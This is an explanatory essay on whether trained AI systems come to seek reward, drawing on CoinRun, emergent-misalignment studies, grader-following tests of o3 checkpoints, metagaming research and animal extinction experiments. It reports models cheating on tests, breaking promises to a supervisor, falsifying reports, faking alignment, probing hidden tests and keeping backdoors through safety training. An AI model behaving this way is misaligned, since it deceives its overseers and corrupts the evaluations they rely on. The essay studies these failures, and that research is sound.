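An agent that runs to the right-hand end may be heading for the wall there or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the system's learned values, which had guided the policy's training, were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. This poses a difficulty for theories that tie desire to expected reward, because the learned values suggest that the agent should have wanted to be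 at the wall, but it never stopped there.

In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so every key was worth picking up. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. It may have done so because it had never had more keys than it needed during training, and so had never learned to leave any behind. This is a simpler explanation than that it had come to value keys for their own sake.

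CoinRun is mainly evidence about whether a disposition carries over to new situations. The agent's skill carried over, but the intended goal did not. The rival explanation is that the agent had no goal and just followed a rule such as "go right unless something is in the way". To distinguish these explanations, Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing how probable a path would be if the system were heading towards a goal with how probable it would be if the system were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, this measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of a system that got stuck. But the measure uses only behaviour, so a regular enough pattern of choices will pass it regardless of what produces the pattern.

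The misplaced goal was also easy to prevent. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later went to the coin wherever it was. The first agents probably had no deep attachment to the right-hand side. The coin was always there in training, so they were never rewarded for distinguishing it from its location.

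### Cheating that spreads

Rewarding a language model for one kind of behaviour can change other behaviour that was never rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the main study, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025). The Anthropic team used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests that a model could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research, and fake agreement with their training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training produces broad misconduct.

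Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a publicly available model, Llama 3.3. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the instructions hinted that cheating was possible. After at most 24 rounds of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then put the models in invented scenarios unrelated to programming. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a violation. Another language model judged the results, and Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores into one measure of misalignment.

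Models became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Misalignment did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat or had no loopholes to exploit. This means the cheating caused the misalignment, not reinforcement learning in general.

The most revealing condition is called inoculation prompting. During training, the experimenters added a sentence to the instructions saying that cheating counted as acceptable in this case. The models cheated and collected their rewards as before, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. (Golechha and colleagues, who ran another replication in 2026, found no measurable benefit from this method in the models they tested.)

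The action and the reward were the same with and without the extra sentence, so they can't explain why only one group went on to misbehave elsewhere. The groups differed in how their instructions described the action. Similarly, a certificate affected the nursery-school children in the drawing experiment differently depending on whether they had agreed to draw for it.

These results show that something more general than a programming trick carried over to new situations, but not that reward gave the models a taste for harm. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people who cheat also lie and betray others, so a model that has cheated may go on to act like those people in other ways. On this explanation, the reward selected a character the model had already learned from its training text. Inoculation would then work because breaking a rule with permission doesn't fit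 that character.

Although the description of the action matters a great deal, changing a model's beliefs about cheating beforehand did not protect it in an experiment by Jose and Stastny. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended the view in debate. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary cheating runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126, about 0.008.

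Documents could steer what a model learned when the connection was new to it. When another set of documents linked cheating to particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny infer that an association the model already has, such as the one between cheating and wrongdoing, is much harder to override. Their findings come from one model, and the documents had already raised its misalignment a little in one scenario before it learned to cheat. Still, the findings are a reason not to rely on what a model says it approves of, because this model's stated opinion of cheating did not predict how learning to cheat would change it.

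### Do models look for what the grader rewards?

A model that has learned to cheat may know only a few tricks, or it may look for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, built a test to distinguish these two cases. The test is like moving the seeds to the other arm of the maze and seeing where the rat goes.

The experimenters train two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents include the users' opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader's might generalise it to users. Neither set describes how any model behaves, so there is no behaviour to copy. Both copies then write code, and the experimenters compare how often each uses double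 quotation marks.

The method worked fairly well on models with known aims. The experimenters trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the test nearly always identified the right aim. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the test to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. This time the documents were about honesty instead of quotation marks.

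| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares odds because percentages can't show much change near 0 or 100. When the grader rewarded breaking the promise and OpenAI's leadership wanted it kept, the late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time, which is odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1. When the grader rewarded keeping the promise and leadership wanted it broken, the late checkpoint broke it 9% of the time, or about 0.1 to 1. It was therefore mostly following the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

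In the tests on coding style, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly against every rival, while behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than those tricks.

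This is good evidence that the late checkpoint had more than a fixed habit, because it changed its behaviour when it learned something new about what the grader rewarded. The result is relevant both to carry-over and to whether the checkpoint aimed at the signal. The experiment was not quite a devaluation test, because the experimenters moved the reward without making it worthless. To test devaluation, they would have to convince a model that the grader's score no longer mattered and see whether it stopped following the grader.

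The rival explanation, that the behavior comes from training text, is weaker here. That text includes accounts of AI systems that please their graders, but the early checkpoint had been trained on much the same text and responded far less. Reward must have added something, even if it only taught the model to use what was in the text. Still, the evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have unintended effects. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

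### What models write about reward

Researchers can also read the reasoning that models write before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI studied the same stage of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character lacks. Metagaming increased during training in tests of both ability and conduct. In at least one setting, it increased while total reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

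*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical that the published transcripts show this at all. The transcripts are often hard to interpret. The model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was assessing it, and mixed up "training" with "evaluation". Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself. They also ran some of the Anthropic study's tests for broad misconduct and found no such misconduct. This result doesn't contradict that study, because successful cheating remained very rare in this part of o3's training.

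A smaller experiment, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, paired a simple instruction with a conflicting hint that answering with an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It sometimes did so even when told in the instructions that following the hint would be misaligned.

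In the discussion that followed, some readers took this as a sign that the model wanted only a high score on the current task. The experimenter replied that nobody could tell, because a model that pursued reward to protect some other aim would write about reward just as often, and this one could reason its way to almost any interpretation of a task. Written reasoning therefore shows that a model is considering reward, but not whether it values reward for its own sake.

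Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal patterns for tasks that are easier to cheat on and tasks that are harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This meets Skinner's condition for including an inner state in an explanation.

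Models sometimes also act on an interest in scoring. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find out about a task's hidden tests.

### When would reward-seeking emerge?

Alignment researchers have a toy model of why reward-seeking might grow with training. It assumes that on each attempt, a system either reasons about reward or relies on skills that are specific to the task. Its average reward is then:

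average reward = pS + (1 − p)L

Here p is the probability that it reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on local skill. Training can raise the average by increasing p or by improving S or L. If we express p and L as log-odds and follow the slope of the formula, the pushes on them are:

push on reward-seeking = p(1 − p)(S − L)

push on local skill = (1 − p)L(1 − L)

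Suppose reward-seeking is rare but effective, with p = 0.01, S = 0.8 and L = 0.4. The push on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004. The push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, so local skill initially improves about 60 times as fast. By the time reward-seeking might have spread, the system may be so good at the task that reasoning about reward no longer gives it an advantage.

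Now suppose the system trains on 100 different tasks. Reasoning about reward helps with all of them, so the pushes toward it add up to about 0.4. If skill at one task doesn't help with the others, each local skill still gets a push of only 0.24, which is weaker than the push toward reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for its push to be the stronger one.

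In CoinRun, more varied training made the agent pursue the intended goal. In the toy model, variety can instead lead the agent to pursue reward itself, because reward is the one thing every task has in common. Varied training removes a mistaken goal only if some of the new situations penalise it, but a competent reward-seeker does well in all of them.

The toy model makes strong assumptions. It treats reward-seeking and local skill as separate, though a system that reasons about reward still needs skill to earn it. Other abilities, such as arithmetic, also help with many tasks but aren't reward-seeking. The model also assumes that reward-seeking earns more than the alternative at the start, which may be false for many tasks. The growth seen in o3 fits the toy model, but one training run is too little to test it against other explanations.

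### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

To have a preference rather than just a pattern of choices, a system needs something that ranks its options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

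They then fitted a formula much like the one that turns readers' choices between poems into scores:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. The better the formula predicts choices that it was not fitted to, the more the choices resemble those of an agent with one underlying ranking.

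The formula fitted larger models better, and their choices rarely formed a cycle like that of the poetry readers. If a model chose between each pair of three outcomes by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible results would be circular, so it would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time on average. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. They also valued an intermediate state roughly according to how likely it was to lead to a good result, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities in the question were unrealistic.

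Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Two of their results suggest that the rankings influence the models' choices. A simple formula could predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, and when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But predicting a ranking from a network's activity doesn't show that the ranking causes the choices. The open questions are also a modest test of whether the rankings carry over to other situations, because a hypothetical choice about a painting has no real consequences. The study did not devalue an outcome or separate an outcome from its signal.

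It also gives little support to the idea that reward produced the rankings. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train the models on overlapping text. In most human writing, being rescued is better than drowning, so a model that imitates this writing well will produce a fairly consistent ranking without being rewarded for it. Even if the ranking was copied from people, it could still guide the model's choices.

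### The same question in a news article and a video

Wording alone does not seem to be the main problem with models' answers, although critics object that the answers depend on how one asks. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models difficult medical cases and rephrased the parts that concerned values, changing up to all of the words. The models changed their decisions less than 9 per cent of the time on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent found by asking the same question again.

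The surrounding task matters much more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts (a plain question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script) and collected over 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six points, such as which had the better "vibes" and which was more democratic. The researchers tested every pair of contexts for each model and each point, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. Chance would produce about 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least.

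In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same across contexts, but the order within them often changed, as did the rates at which models would trade one thing for another. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which attracted attention because it seemed to reveal a hidden value. Trhlik and colleagues found that such rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 when only the context changed, so a figure like "ten to one" is not a fixed fact about a model.

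The values a model expresses also seem to depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long ones.

The models could still have preferences despite these results, since a ranking can depend on the situation. People also choose differently in different roles. A journalist who praises one country in an article, for example, may prefer another for her holidays. But a video script is written in the voice of its presenter, so the model's choices there may express what such a person would say. If so, the experiment measured the model's picture of a presenter. The plain question has the same problem, because a bare choice between A and B also resembles a kind of text, such as a questionnaire. Trhlik and colleagues found that it too produced a distinct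 set of judgements rather than an average of the others.

### Does further training remove what was learned?

A model in ordinary use no longer learns, so only further training can test whether its dispositions outlast their reward.

Some dispositions are easy to train away. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave low ratings to futures in which someone had reversed their rankings. These low ratings evidently did not protect a model from change. When the experimenters retrained one to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, its political bias fell, including on new questions. OpenAI trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert misconduct fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent, though rare serious failures remained and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

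The results for reasoning about reward are mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint of o3 with the released version, which had been through safety training.

| Situation | Reasoning about grading or oversight before safety training | In the released model |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that cannot be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A test in which a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

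In the second situation, misconduct also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In the third, it rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Even where misconduct fell, the model may have started to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down reasoning that still took place. OpenAI's researchers were still looking for a way to tell which had happened.

Other dispositions have resisted training designed to remove them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when given a particular cue, and standard safety training did not eliminate the behavior. Jose and Stastny, however, cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who trained models on documents meant to improve their conduct and found that the effects often disappeared during later training.

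### What comes back after extinction

Animals show a similar mixture, and psychologists have studied it for much longer. Ivan Pavlov noticed that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal would often start again after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. In renewal, a rat learns to press a lever in one box, then stops pressing in a second box that looks and smells different, where the lever produces nothing. Back in the first box, it presses again, although the lever still produces nothing. A few free pellets can also restart the pressing. In resurgence, a rat gives up one lever while a second one produces food, then goes back to the first when the second stops producing it.

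The psychologist Mark Bouton argues that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place. The rat also learns that pressing doesn't bring food here and now, and this new lesson depends heavily on the surroundings. Simple temporal-difference learning can't reproduce this. In the worked example, the click's learned value fell from 0.875 to 0.055 over four trials without food. The algorithm keeps no record of the higher value, so neither a rest nor a return to the old box would restore it.

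Large networks can learn more than one lesson, and some of their failures resemble renewal. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common treatments for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden, so that it reappears in particular contexts. The uneven results for o3 could have a similar cause, if the model learned that certain conduct was unacceptable in one kind of situation but did not apply the lesson to another. There may also be a parallel to relearning. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that reasoning about the reward process increased again when safety-trained models went through more capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth.

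Spontaneous recovery has no obvious counterpart in a stored network, which does not change overnight. Resurgence is the closest match, because engineers usually remove a behaviour by rewarding something else in its place rather than by withholding reward and waiting. An experimenter could test for resurgence by training a model to cheat, rewarding honest solutions until the cheating stopped, and then ending that reward. If the model went back to cheating sooner than an untrained model discovered the same cheats, the earlier reward would have left a lasting effect.

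A returning behaviour would have more possible explanations in a language model than in a rat. A rat that presses again in its old box has probably kept some link between the lever and food, because it has no other source for the idea. A model that misbehaves again in a familiar setting may have kept a disposition that reward instilled, or it may be continuing the kind of text in which misbehaviour usually comes next.
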